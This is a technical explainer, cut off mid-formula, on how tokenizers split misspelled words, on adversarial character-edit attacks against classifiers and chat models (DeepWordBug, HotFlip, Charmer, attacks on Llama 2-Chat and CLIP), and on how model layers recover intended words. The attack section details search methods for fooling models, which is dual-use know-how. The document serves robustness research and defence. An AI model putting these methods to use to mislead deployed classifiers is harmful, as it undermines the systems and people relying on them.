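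Tokenizers split many correctly spelled words into pieces. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* gives the examples "b, ury" for "bury" and "O, str, ich, es" for "Ostriches". In a sample of English sentences, the subword tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues examined split between 10% and 56% of the words. When a word is already split, an edit may change very little. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits Turkish "saatteki" ("in the hour") into "s, aat, te, ki" and its misspelling "saatdeki" into "s, aat, de, ki", so only one piece of the four differs. The tokenizers of Gemma-2 and BLOOM even split the misspelling more sensibly than the correct form. They split the correct form into "sa, atte, ki" and the misspelling into "saat, de, ki", which keeps "saat", the word for hour, whole.

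Some edits replace one token with another without splitting the word. "Week" and "weak", for example, are both single tokens. When Altıntaş and colleagues asked 14 models how many days are in a "weak", 6 got the answer wrong.

### No single vector to look up

Each token has its own embedding, learned from the places in the training text where the tokenizer produced that token. In the toy text above, "lo" is a token only in "low", because in "local" and "lock" it merges into a longer token. The tokens "r" and "al" appear only in "royal". All three embeddings for "loral" therefore come from words other than "local". Formento, Foo and colleagues (2023) write in *Using Punctuation as an Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based NLP Systems* that character-level attacks force the tokenizer to process "multiple unrelated embeddings instead of the original".

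The misspelled word therefore has no nearest neighbor of its own at the input. Each of its three pieces is a vocabulary entry, so the nearest neighbor of "al" is "al" itself, with a cosine similarity of 1. Averaging the three embeddings would give one vector, but the average ignores order, so it would be the same for "alrlo".

The earliest vector that can represent the whole string is a hidden state inside the model. In a model that reads from left to right, such as GPT-2, the hidden state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The model has all three pieces only when it reaches the last one, "al", so a nearest-neighbor comparison for the whole string should use the hidden state there. The layers may or may not have recovered "local" by that point.

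A typo changes both the letters in a word and the way the tokenizer splits them. Researchers can isolate the effect of the split by dividing correctly spelled text in an unusual way, for example by giving a model "prob" and "able" instead of "probable". *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports such a test on the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Splitting Chinese text into single characters lowered the model's score by only about 3% on each of two tasks.

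In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) looked for the same effect in hidden states. They gave OLMo-2-7B programming problems split into the usual tokens and into unusual ones, and measured how far the hidden state at the end of the prompt moved. The shift shrank considerably during training but did not disappear, and its average grew in the final layer. The average shift from typos also settled during training in every layer except the final one, where it grew.

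*Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports contrary evidence that models generally do better on inputs in which no word is split. But tokenizers mostly split rare words, and a text with rare words may be harder for other reasons. The tests with unchanged text are better evidence because the wording stays the same. They suggest that a trained model can cope fairly well with a familiar word in unfamiliar pieces, such as "local" split into "lo, c, al". After a typo, however, the pieces no longer spell the word. If "local" becomes "loral", the pieces "lo, r, al" could equally come from a misspelling of "coral" or "floral".

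### Fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizers

If the way a tokenizer splits a misspelled word matters, models with different tokenizers should perform differently on the same typos. Released models are a poor test because they also differ in size, design and training text. Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained 14 models that differed only in their tokenizers. Each had about one billion parameters, and all shared the same architecture, starting values and mixture of text in five languages. The tokenizers' vocabularies range from 259 entries for ByT5's, which reads single bytes, to more than 250,000 for several others.

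Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, but that was 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5 and 471 for Gemma-2. The researchers retrained four models on identical text to check whether this difference mattered, and found that robustness was much the same.

The test consists mainly of 40 easy multiple-choice questions, such as "The capital of France is", which native speakers translated and then altered in many ways. The score is the relative drop in accuracy:

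drop = (accuracy on original questions − accuracy on altered questions) / accuracy on original questions

A model that falls from 95% to 76% has a drop of 0.20. These are some of the results (each name refers to the tokenizer, not to the released model of that name):

| Tokenizer | English typos | English keyboard errors | English deletions | All noise, five languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
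| Llama-3.2 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Aya | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| mBERT | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| ByT5 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Comma | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Qwen-3 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that tokenizers that favor whole words tend to be less robust to noise. They reason that one wrong character turns a familiar token into unfamiliar fragments, whereas a tokenizer with smaller pieces splits the correct and misspelled words more consistently.

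The averages over all noise give this some support. mBERT, whose tokenizer leaves about 90% of English words whole, has the second-worst score, while ByT5, which splits everything into bytes, ties for the best. But on English typos, mBERT's performance drops less than ByT5's. The researchers also found no significant correlation between their measures of how much a tokenizer splits words and how well its model did on the test. The conclusion is plausible, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

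The differences between individual tokenizers are also uncertain. The English part of the test has 1,180 questions across 42 kinds of alteration, or about 28 per kind, so a single question can move a score by three or four points. The gap between 0.08 and 0.11 may come from one question. The researchers trained the Llama-3.2 version from three random starting points, and its drop for all English noise was 0.09, 0.09 and 0.14. The drop ranges from 0.10 to 0.19 across the 14 tokenizers, so chance alone can produce about half the spread.

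Larger models handled English noise better. With the Llama-3.2 tokenizer, the drop was 0.20 for a model with 300 million parameters, 0.15 for one billion and 0.09 for seven billion. With the Qwen-3 tokenizer, the one-billion-parameter model had a drop of 0.16, while the released model Qwen3-8B-Base, which is larger and had much more training, scored slightly better on the noisy English questions than on the originals. Size made little difference for most other kinds of alteration, and the researchers conclude that the tokenizer matters more overall.

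A tokenizer splits "doctro" the same way whichever model uses it, so the fragments alone don't determine whether the answer is wrong. *Tokenization Falling Short* (Chai, Fang and colleagues, 2024) found that such problems affect larger models less, although typos still affect them. A typo that does no visible harm on a question as easy as the capital of France may also cause errors on harder tasks.

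### Typos compared with other noise

A multiple-choice test registers damage only if it changes the answer. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, used a finer measure, the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to each next token. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models on 300 passages from Wikipedia. In one condition they replaced characters with neighboring keys, and in another they replaced whole tokens with random ones. The loss for the smallest GPT-2 was:

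| Alteration | None | 5% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard typos (% of characters) | 3.92 | 5.91 | 7.19 | 6.96 |
| Random tokens (% of tokens) | 3.92 | 4.81 | 8.57 | 10.24 |

A loss of 3.92 means the model typically gives the next token a probability of 1 in 50. This falls to about 1 in 370 with 5% typos and about 1 in 120 with 5% random tokens. The typos had a similar effect on the Qwen2.5 models, where the average increase in loss was about 0.1 smaller than for the GPT-2 models.

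The 5% typo rate applies to letters, while the 5% random-token rate applies to tokens. A five-letter word stays intact only if none of its letters changes, which has a probability of 0.95⁵, or 77%. Typos therefore damage about 23% of five-letter words, whereas replacing 5% of tokens damages about 5% of the words that consist of one token. Typos raise the loss 2.2 times as much as random tokens do (by 1.99 instead of 0.89) but damage more than four times as many words, so a word damaged by typos adds roughly half as much to the loss as a word replaced by a random token.

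Even that comparison is rough, because the loss measures more than how well the model understands the text. Chan and colleagues' formula averages the loss over every token in the sequence, including the pieces of any misspelled word. A model would have little reason to predict "r" after "lo", so the loss would rise at that point even if the model went on to read the word correctly.

Typos also change how many tokens the loss is averaged over. As the typo rate rises from 30% to 50%, the average loss falls from 7.19 to 6.96, even though the model's output moves further from its output for the clean passage. A likely reason is that badly damaged text breaks into single characters, which are easier to guess than whole words. If "local" has a loss of 6 as one token and its three fragments have losses of 5, 4 and 3, the average falls to 4 while the total doubles to 12. When tokens are replaced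 instead, their number stays the same and the average loss keeps rising.

Chan and colleagues also compared the hidden states for clean and altered text, using a similarity score called centered kernel alignment. Typos and random characters gave the lowest similarity of the six alterations they tried. But the score pairs hidden states by position, and a split word shifts every later token:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
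|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text | the | local | paper | reported | that |
| With a typo | the | lo | r | al | paper |

The comparison pairs "paper" with "r" and "that" with "paper", so the hidden states would differ even if the model had recovered the intended word perfectly. The researchers cut all passages to the same length, but they warn that this doesn't line up the meanings, so the low similarity reflects both real changes in the representation and shifted positions. Jain and colleagues avoided most of this problem by comparing only the hidden states at the end of the prompt.

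*When Is Noise Response Universal?* (Tao, Friedland and Kong, 2026) compared replacing random characters with deleting random words and found that, at the same percentage, the character edits changed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much. Part of the gap arises because one percentage counts characters and the other counts words. Replacing 10% of characters damages 41% of five-letter words, which alone accounts for a factor of about four. The gap widens further because a damaged word often splits into several tokens. Deleting "local" removes one token, but replacing its "c" with "r" produces "lo, r, al", which takes three token edits, one replacement and two insertions.

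Tao and colleagues then measured the effect on nine models that turn a whole sentence into one vector. They scored each model by how well the similarity of its vectors matched human ratings of how similar two sentences are. As the share ε of altered characters or words grows, this score falls roughly as

score(ε) / score(0) = e^(−kε)

where a larger k means a faster decline. For deleted words, k was between 1.41 and 1.57 in all nine models. For replaced characters, it ranged from 5.68 to 8.70. The researchers attribute the wider range mainly to the tokenizers, since models that share one differ much less under character noise.

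These values allow a rough estimate of the harm per word. At low rates, altering a share ε of characters changes about 5ε of five-letter words. If misspelling a word were exactly as harmful as deleting it, k for characters would be about five times 1.5, or 7.5, which lies within the measured range. So in these models, a random wrong letter seems to do about as much harm as deleting the word. The estimate ignores that longer words, which often carry more of the meaning, are more likely to be altered.

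Tao and colleagues also compared edits that changed the token sequence by the same amount, and found that removing a content word moved the sentence's vector more than misspelling one. This is compatible with the two edits doing equal harm per word, because a misspelling usually changes more tokens than a deletion and so does less harm per changed token.

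## How an attacker chooses which characters to change

An attacker has to choose which word to alter and how to alter it. Most random typos are poor choices of both word and edit. In the review "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", misspelling "is" will hardly affect a program that sorts reviews into positive and negative, but misspelling "favorite" might. Tests with random typos therefore consist mostly of edits that an attacker would try and then discard.

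Roth and colleagues describe every attack of this kind by its goal, its permitted edits, its search method and its constraints, such as a maximum number of edits. In most of the attacks below, the goal is any wrong answer, and the attacks differ mainly in their search method.

### Scoring words without seeing inside the model

DeepWordBug, the 2018 program by Gao and colleagues, needs only the probabilities that a classifier returns. It scores every word by how much the classifier relies on it, then misspells the words with the highest scores. Gao and colleagues tried four scores. Each compares the classifier's probability for its answer on two pieces of text (the probabilities here are invented):

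| Score | What the program compares | Example for "favorite" |
|---|---|---|
| Replace-1 | The whole text, with and without the word replaced by the unknown token | 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 |
| Temporal head | The text up to the word, with and without the word | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |
| Temporal tail | The text from the word onward, with and without the word | 0.88 − 0.53 = 0.35 |
| Combined | The head score plus λ times the tail score | 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65 for λ = 1 |

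The program then works down the ranking and makes one random edit per word until it has used its budget. It may swap two neighboring letters, as in "herat" for "heart", or replace, delete or insert a single letter. The number of queries grows only in proportion to the length of the text, because the program doesn't search for the best misspelling of each word. That search is unnecessary against a whole-word model, since nearly every misspelling becomes the unknown token. Gao and colleagues found that the kind of edit made little difference against such models, except that a swap uses two units of the budget.

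They tested the attack on eight collections of news stories, reviews, emails and other texts, with a budget of 30 units of edit distance per text. One target, the Word-LSTM, reads a text word by word in both directions and looks up each word in a fixed list. The other, the Char-CNN, is a convolutional network that reads single characters. The table gives the average share of the original accuracy that each classifier lost:

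| How the program chose what to alter | Word-LSTM | Char-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8% | 11.0% |
| Replace-1 score | 63.0% | 48.6% |
| Temporal head score | 44.4% | 11.1% |
| Temporal tail score | 68.1% | 31.8% |
| Combined score | 64.4% | 30.4% |

On AG News, a collection of news stories in four topic classes, attacks using the tail score cut the word model's accuracy from 90.5% to 21.3%, which is worse than guessing. The altered texts also worked on models the program had not queried. When Gao and colleagues passed them to similar networks, accuracy fell from around 90% to between 20% and 50%.

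The measured harm from random edits to the word model looks too low, though. The average AG News story in this test has 41 words, so 30 misspellings should make about three-quarters of them unrecognizable, yet accuracy fell only from 90.5% to 89.3%. Random edits did the most harm to the emails, which are the longest texts and should have suffered least. Perhaps the program often picked empty positions at the end of short texts, where edits had no effect. Chosen edits probably do far more harm than random ones, since later experiments with other attacks found the same, but the tenfold difference may be exaggerated.

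Gao and colleagues also tried a white-box method that ranked words by the size of the gradient, which measures how sensitive the model's output is to each word. On the word model it did much worse than all four black-box scores, with an average loss of 16%. That figure may be too low, because for AG News the paper lists a loss of 10% beside a fall from 90.5% to 48.5%, which is a loss of 46%. On the character model the average loss was 22%, twice that of the temporal head score but less than that of the other three. Gao and colleagues conclude that the gradient is a poor measure of a word's importance. But the size of the gradient doesn't depend on which edit the program will make, whereas HotFlip uses the gradient to compare particular edits.

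### HotFlip's estimate

A character model receives each letter as a list with one entry per symbol of the alphabet. The entry for that letter is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing "c" with "r" therefore changes the "c" entry from 1 to 0 and the "r" entry from 0 to 1.

Let J be the model's loss on a text, here the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct class. The gradient contains one number for every entry at every position, which gives the rate at which J would rise if that entry grew slightly. If J were a straight line between the two texts, replacing letter a with letter b would change it by the rate for b times +1 plus the rate for a times −1:

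predicted rise in J = (gradient at b) − (gradient at a)

Suppose the third letter of "local" has these gradients:

| Letter | Gradient | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| c (the present letter) | 0.20 | 0 |
| r | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| t | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| v | −0.10 | −0.30 |

HotFlip would choose "r" unless it estimated that changing a letter elsewhere in the text would raise the loss more. If the loss is 0.30 before the edit, the model gives the correct class a probability of 74%. The estimated loss after the edit is 1.00, which corresponds to a probability of 37%.

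One forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient are enough to predict the effect of every replacement at every position. For a story of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols, there are 13,800 possible replacements, and testing each one directly would take a separate forward pass.

The gradient estimate is faster but less accurate than running the model on every edit. Roth and colleagues point out that it assumes the loss is close to linear and that nothing else in the text changes. They think neither assumption holds in most cases, although the search usually finds a successful edit anyway. A letter can't be changed by a small amount, so the real loss after the edit might be 0.6 or 1.5 instead of the estimated 1.00. One remedy they describe is to use the gradient to shortlist edits and then run the model on each one.

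HotFlip treats insertions and deletions as chains of replacements, because they shift the rest of the word. With a blank after the end of the word, the letters change as follows:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | l | o | c | a | l | (blank) |
| Insert "x" | l | o | c | x | a | l |
| Delete "c" | l | o | a | l | (blank) | (blank) |

Both edits consist of three replacements, so the program adds up three differences between gradients. To avoid favoring longer chains, Ebrahimi and colleagues divide the sum by √(2N), where N is the number of replacements. An insertion with a predicted rise of 0.90 would then score 0.90/√6 = 0.37. Replacing "c" with "r" scores 0.70/√2 = 0.49, so the program chooses it despite its smaller predicted rise. This adjustment may partly explain why HotFlip chose replacements about 80% of the time in the experiments.

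Most texts need more than one edit, and the best first edit isn't always part of the best pair, so HotFlip uses beam search. It keeps a fixed number of promising altered texts, say ten, computes a new gradient for each, extends each by its best next edits, and keeps the ten with the highest total estimated increase in loss. With a beam of width b and a budget of r edits, this takes on the order of br forward passes and as many backward passes. For a text of length L and an alphabet of size |V|, computing the exact loss of every possible edit would take on the order of brL|V| forward passes. With a beam of ten, 20 edits, 200 characters and 70 symbols, HotFlip needs about 200 passes in each direction instead of 2.8 million forward passes.

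### What HotFlip did to a news classifier

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked their AG News classifier using beam search with a width of ten, and created altered versions of 10% of the 7,600 test stories. To make the classifier give a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.5, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about eight in a story of 200 characters. When they counted only wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.9, the attack still succeeded on over 90% of the stories. People sorted the altered stories almost as well as the originals.

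Sometimes changing one letter was enough to change the classifier's answer. In a story about the South African township of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the classifier from 57% "World" to 95% "Sci/Tech". Its first answer had fairly low confidence, which probably made this story easier to attack than most.

Ebrahimi and colleagues then trained new classifiers on altered texts, a method called adversarial training, and attacked them with replacements only. This time they used the whole test set and counted wrong answers at any confidence:

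| Texts added in training | Errors on unaltered stories | Success of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Harmful noise added to the character vectors | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip replacements | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on random changes hardly helped, although it exposed the classifier to plenty of misspellings. Training on HotFlip's own edits helped much more, but the attack still worked on more than two-thirds of the stories, a success rate Ebrahimi and colleagues call unacceptable. They attribute this mainly to the way training saved time by computing one gradient per text and making all the replacements at once, whereas the test attack used the full beam search.

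The attack rates for HotFlip and DeepWordBug are outdated, because both attacks are from 2018 and targeted small networks trained for a single task.

### Charmer

After HotFlip, many researchers turned to attacks that replace whole words, partly because spelling correctors seemed to handle character edits. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that character attacks are still relevant. They write that word replacements often change a sentence's meaning, and they cite a paper whose own attack did so in 56.5% of cases. They also argue that the correctors had succeeded only because the tests forbade certain edits, such as changing a word's first letter. When they lifted these rules, their own attack completely broke two such defenses.

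The Charmer attack needs no gradient, so it also works on models that split words into tokens. It first inserts a placeholder between every pair of characters and at both ends of the text. This turns "local" into "·l·o·c·a·l·", which has 11 positions, and a text of n characters into one with 2n + 1. Replacing the symbol at one position and then removing the placeholders can produce every possible edit of one character. Replacing the "c" with "r" gives "loral", replacing the dot after the "c" with "x" gives "locxal", and replacing the "c" with a dot gives "loal".

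Charmer finds the most promising positions by trying a space in each one and recording the loss. If the position already holds a space, it deletes the space instead. It keeps the 20 positions with the highest loss and tries a deletion and every symbol of the alphabet in each. It then makes the edit with the highest loss permanent and repeats the search on the altered text, because one edit can change which position matters next. It stops when the model's answer is wrong or after 10 edits (20 for AG News, where the texts are longer).

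The film-review sentences in SST-2, a standard test of classifying opinions as positive or negative, have 214 positions on average. With an alphabet of 70 symbols, trying every option at every position would take 214 × 71 = 15,194 runs of the model per edit. Charmer needs 214 runs to choose 20 positions and 20 × 71 to try the options there, or 1,634 in all. In tests limited to a single edit, Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that the attack succeeded much less often when they picked the candidate positions at random. Trying more than 20 positions improved the results little.

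For classifiers, Charmer uses a loss that compares scores directly:

loss = (highest score of any wrong class) − (score of the correct class)

While the answer is correct, the loss is the negative of the margin, which is the amount by which the chosen answer's score exceeds the next best. Suppose a classifier gives a review 2.1 for "positive", the correct class, and 0.4 for "negative". The margin is 1.7 and the loss is −1.7. If one edit changes the scores to 1.2 and 0.9, the loss rises to −0.3, but the answer is still right. If a second edit changes them to 0.8 and 1.1, the loss is 0.3 and the attack has succeeded. The smaller a text's margin, the less an attacker has to shift the scores.

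Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared Charmer with DeepWordBug and other attacks on versions of BERT trained for five tasks. MNLI and RTE ask whether one sentence follows from another, and QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question. The success rates and the average edit distances were:

| Task | Charmer, success | Charmer, edits | DeepWordBug, success | DeepWordBug, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
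| AG News | 98.5% | 3.7 | 60.5% | 11.8 |
| MNLI | 100% | 1.1 | 84.9% | 2.3 |
| QNLI | 97.7% | 1.9 | 71.6% | 4.5 |
| RTE | 97.0% | 1.6 | 65.7% | 1.6 |
| SST-2 | 100% | 1.5 | 81.4% | 3.7 |

On RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, Charmer succeeded on 96.9% to 100% of the texts. DeepWordBug was faster, but it picks its edits at random, while Charmer tests each one.

Running a larger model hundreds of times per edit takes a lot of computation, so the researchers used a reduced version of the attack on Llama 2-Chat, a chat model with seven billion parameters. This version masks each token in turn to find the important ones, looks for positions only within those, and keeps a single position. It succeeded on 95.5% of the SST-2 texts, 93.5% of QNLI and 97.1% of RTE, while DeepWordBug managed about 50% on each. (The paper claims more than 95% on every test, but its own QNLI figure is lower.) The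 chat model was therefore about as easy to fool as BERT, despite being many times larger. Llama 2 dates from 2023, however, so these rates are weak evidence about the strongest current models.

### Attacks since 2025

In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight text-editing attacks on Jev, a model that returns a choice or a score instead of written text. In the four groups of tasks where they ran all eight, Charmer had the highest success rate but also needed the most queries.

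Raw success rates can include edits that change the meaning of the text. If an edit turns "not good" into "now good", a model that changes its answer has made no mistake. Lan and colleagues gave each altered text to two other language models and counted the attack as a success only if both could still find the original answer. This cut the combined success rate of all their attacks on Jev from 69.7% to 36.6%. The total includes word replacements, rewritten sentences and altered sensor readings, so the correction for misspellings alone may be smaller. Charmer's 2024 figures were not checked this way, and its rules allow edits that produce a different real word.

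Lan and colleagues also passed the same altered texts to five other models without adjusting them. Between 12.5% and 22.5% of the attacks still succeeded after the check. An attacker who can't query the target may therefore succeed sometimes by searching for effective changes on a different model.

Scoring words in a black-box attack normally requires class probabilities, which a chat model may not return. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes an attacker who asks the model how confident it is and uses the stated confidence in place of the probability. The attacker can alter the user's question, the standing instructions, or the worked examples that come with the question.

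In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) sped up the search so that they could run the attack on every text during training. Their program tests a space at each of 50 random positions, keeps the most harmful position, then tries 50 random symbols there. The number of tests therefore doesn't depend on the length of the text. Attacking a batch of 128 texts took 3.2 seconds, compared with 118 for Charmer with 20 positions, and the model trained with the faster attack was almost as robust as the one trained with Charmer.

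### Loss and distance

All the classifier attacks above search for a higher loss. None of them tries to move a word's vector as far as possible. HotFlip's formula shows how the two are related. The news classifier turns each letter into a learned vector, so the difference between the two gradients can also be written as

predicted rise in J = g · (e_b − e_a)

where e_a and e_b are the vectors of the old and the new letter, and g is the gradient with respect to the letter's vector. The rise depends on the length of the shift e_b − e_a, but also on its direction. A shift perpendicular to g has no predicted effect, however long it is.

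The same applies to whole words. Suppose a classifier uses only the first of the two numbers in a word's vector, and the intended word has the vector (1, 1). One misspelling has the vector (1, −1). Its cosine similarity to the intended word is 0, but the number the classifier uses is still 1. Another misspelling has the vector (0.2, 1). Its cosine similarity is 0.83, but the number the classifier uses falls to 0.2. An attacker looking for the misspelling farthest from the intended word would choose the first, while one looking for the largest increase in the classifier's loss would choose the second.

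The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. In the Word-LSTM, misspellings of random words and of chosen words nearly all map to the same vector, that of the unknown token, yet misspelling the chosen words did far more damage. Those words may lie somewhat farther from that vector, which Gao and colleagues didn't measure, but it seems more likely that the classifier relies on them more. HotFlip's list of altered words with strange neighbors can't settle the question either, because it doesn't give the classifier's prediction for each word.

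In the Charmer experiments, Abad Rocamora and colleagues used a separate model to compute a sentence vector for each original and altered text. In the attacks on BERT with AG News, the average cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.95 for Charmer and 0.78 for DeepWordBug, so Charmer, the more successful attack, moved the sentence vectors less. BERT's own vectors may have moved differently, though.

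The 2025 work on faster attacks comes closest to testing distance. It focuses on CLIP, a model that represents captions and images as vectors in one shared space and matches them by cosine similarity. In one experiment, Abad Rocamora and colleagues used Charmer to find edits that moved a caption's vector as far as possible from the original, then gave the edited caption to an image generator that uses CLIP's text vectors. With two edits per caption, two of the first five captions produced completely different pictures.

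They also trained CLIP to keep the vectors of altered texts close to those of the originals. Before this training, one well-chosen edit per text cut accuracy on AG News from 78.7% to 44.5%. Afterwards, it cut accuracy from 78.0% to about 63%, so the training prevented more than half of the damage. This is good evidence that moving a text's vector causes errors in CLIP, which gets its answer directly from comparing vectors. A model with many layers between a word's vector and its answer may behave differently.

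The number of tokens is another possible explanation for the damage. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) compares 16 kinds of character alteration on three models. The more an alteration increased the number of tokens, the more the models' accuracy fell, with rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.96 (1 would mean the two rankings agree perfectly). Alterations that left the tokens mostly intact reduced accuracy only slightly. This is only a correlation, and an alteration that splits a text into many more tokens probably also moves its vectors farther.

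None of these experiments separates the effect of distance from that of loss. A direct test would run two searches on the same texts, one for the largest shift in the model's own vectors and one for the largest loss, and compare how many wrong answers each produced with the same number of edits.

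## How later layers recover the intended word

A language model that writes text may be able to correct a misspelled word before it answers. Llama2-7B, a small model from 2023 used in several experiments below, passes every token through 32 layers. The early layers can combine the pieces of a word into one representation, a process called detokenization. If this also works for misspelled words, the pieces of "loral" could have embeddings unrelated to "local" and still produce a hidden state close to the one for "local".

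### How pieces become a word

Suppose a tokenizer cuts "local" into "loc" and "al". The hidden state at "al" starts as the embedding of "al". Each layer then adds two vectors to this hidden state, one after the other.

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. For the token at position i, it computes a weighted sum:

attention output = a₁ · Vh₁ + a₂ · Vh₂ + … + aᵢ · Vhᵢ

Here h₁ to hᵢ are the hidden states up to that token, V is a learned matrix, and the weights a₁ to aᵢ add up to 1. A layer has several units called heads, which compute such sums in parallel, each with its own V and weights. If "loc" has a high weight in the sum for "al", the hidden state of "al" picks up the information that "loc" came before it. The sum includes no later tokens, so among the word's pieces, only the last can combine information from all of them.

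The feed-forward step works on each token separately:

feed-forward output = n₁(h) · v₁ + n₂(h) · v₂ + …

Each n(h) is one neuron's activation, a number that depends on how well the hidden state h matches a pattern the neuron has learned. Each v is the vector that neuron adds. If some neurons respond strongly to "al" preceded by "loc", and their vectors point toward "local", the hidden state moves toward "local".

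Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for both steps in Llama2-7B. For the attention step, they measured the attention weight from the second piece to the first in 5,571 two-piece words from Wikipedia articles. In the first few layers, this weight was much higher than the weight from a whole-word token to the token before it. It then fell by up to 90%, and in most later layers it was lower than for whole words. The model apparently gathers information from the earlier pieces in the first few layers and uses them little afterwards.

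### Reading a hidden state by its nearest embedding

To find out whether a hidden state represents a particular word, Kaplan and colleagues compared it with the model's input embeddings and picked the closest one. This is a variant of the logit lens, a method that normally compares hidden states with the model's output vectors to see which token it is about to predict. They used input embeddings because they wanted to identify the current word instead of the next one. With invented cosine similarities, the hidden state at the "al" of "loc, al" might develop like this:

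| Hidden state at "al" | Cosine with "al" | Cosine with "coral" | Cosine with "local" | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the input | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.12 | al |
| After layer 4 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.35 | al |
| After layer 15 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.55 | local |

The method needs a word that has its own embedding, so the researchers took words that are normally single tokens and broke them up. In one test they split correctly spelled words at random into two to five pieces. In the other they swapped two neighboring letters, deleted a letter or inserted one, and let the tokenizer split the result. "Development" became "develpoment" ("de, vel, p, oment"), "develoment" ("de, vel, oment") or "develfopment" ("dev, elf, op, ment"). They then checked whether the hidden state at the last piece was closest to the embedding of the original word:

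| Input | Recovered at the best layer | Recovered in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct spelling, artificial split | over 80% | 93.2% |
| Misspelling | about 40% | 66% |

The best layer was around the 15th in both tests. The figures in the last column are higher because they count words that match their embeddings in any layer, and different words match in different layers.

For about a third of the misspelled words, the hidden state was never closest to the embedding of the intended word. The model may still have recovered the meaning of some of these, since the test counts only the exact word as a success. If the hidden state for "develpoment" were closest to "developed", it would count as a failure even though most of the meaning had survived.

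The gap between the two rows is only a rough measure of the harm that wrong letters do beyond splitting the word, because the researchers didn't match the two tests for the number of pieces or where the splits fell. They also made no replacements like "loral" for "local".

Each word came with the 100 tokens before it, so the model might have predicted some words from context without using their pieces. This probably explains only a small part of the recovery, because removing the context gave similar results, with only slightly lower rates. Llama2-7B is also a poor guide to newer models, since Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, which Kaplan and colleagues also tested, were better at recovering misspelled words.

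Many words have no embedding of their own because the tokenizer always splits them. In one experiment, researchers took the hidden state of such a word's last piece and inserted it into a new prompt asking the model to repeat the word. With hidden states from layers 5 to 7, Llama2-7B produced the full word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. For 22.6% of the words, it couldn't produce the word from any layer's hidden state. The experiment included no typos, but misspellings of these words may be especially hard to recover, since the model doesn't seem to form a single representation even of the correct spelling.

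### What happens when recovery fails

Kaplan and colleagues also tested whether the feed-forward layers are necessary for the recovery. They split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and looked for layers where the feed-forward output at "ing" was closest to the embedding of "eating". They found this in about 5% of layers. When they set those outputs to zero, the recovery rate fell from 85% to 18%. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen outputs had little effect.

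They then checked whether the loss of the word also leads to wrong answers. They asked for the capitals of countries whose names are normally single tokens:

| Country name | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Whole | 95% |
| Split in two | 88% |
| Split, random feed-forward outputs removed | 74% |
| Split, outputs matching the country's name removed | 41% |

Splitting the name lowered accuracy by only seven points, but removing the outputs that matched the country's name lowered it by another 47. This is fairly direct evidence that the model uses the recovered word to answer the question. Some of the second drop may have a different cause, because the removed outputs could also contain facts about the country. The model still answered 41% of the questions correctly without those outputs.

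### Why "ad, vanced" works and "advance, d" fails

Some splits of a correctly spelled word work much better than others. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, compared different splits of the same words in Llama2-7B. They measured success by what they call canonicity:

canonicity = cosine similarity between the hidden state at the last piece of the split word and the hidden state of the same word as a single token

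Two splits of "advanced", both with the correct letters, led to different predictions from the hidden states of the next-to-last layer. After "ad, vanced", the model predicted almost the same continuations, such as "technology", as after the single token "advanced". After "advance, d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the beginning of "draft" or "diet".

Such failures were much more common when canonicity was low. The model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction after the whole word 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth.

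To find where the recovery happens, Busigin and Pinter copied parts of one run of the model into another. They paired a split that worked with one that failed, such as "po, or" for "poor" and "err, or" for "error". The second piece is the same in both, so any difference in outcome must depend on information from the first piece. They then ran the model on "err, or", but replaced the output of one component at "or" with its output from "po, or". If that component carries the relevant information, the hidden state should now move toward "poor". They measured the effect as a share of the gap:

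share closed = (similarity after the swap − similarity before) / (similarity in the successful run − similarity before)

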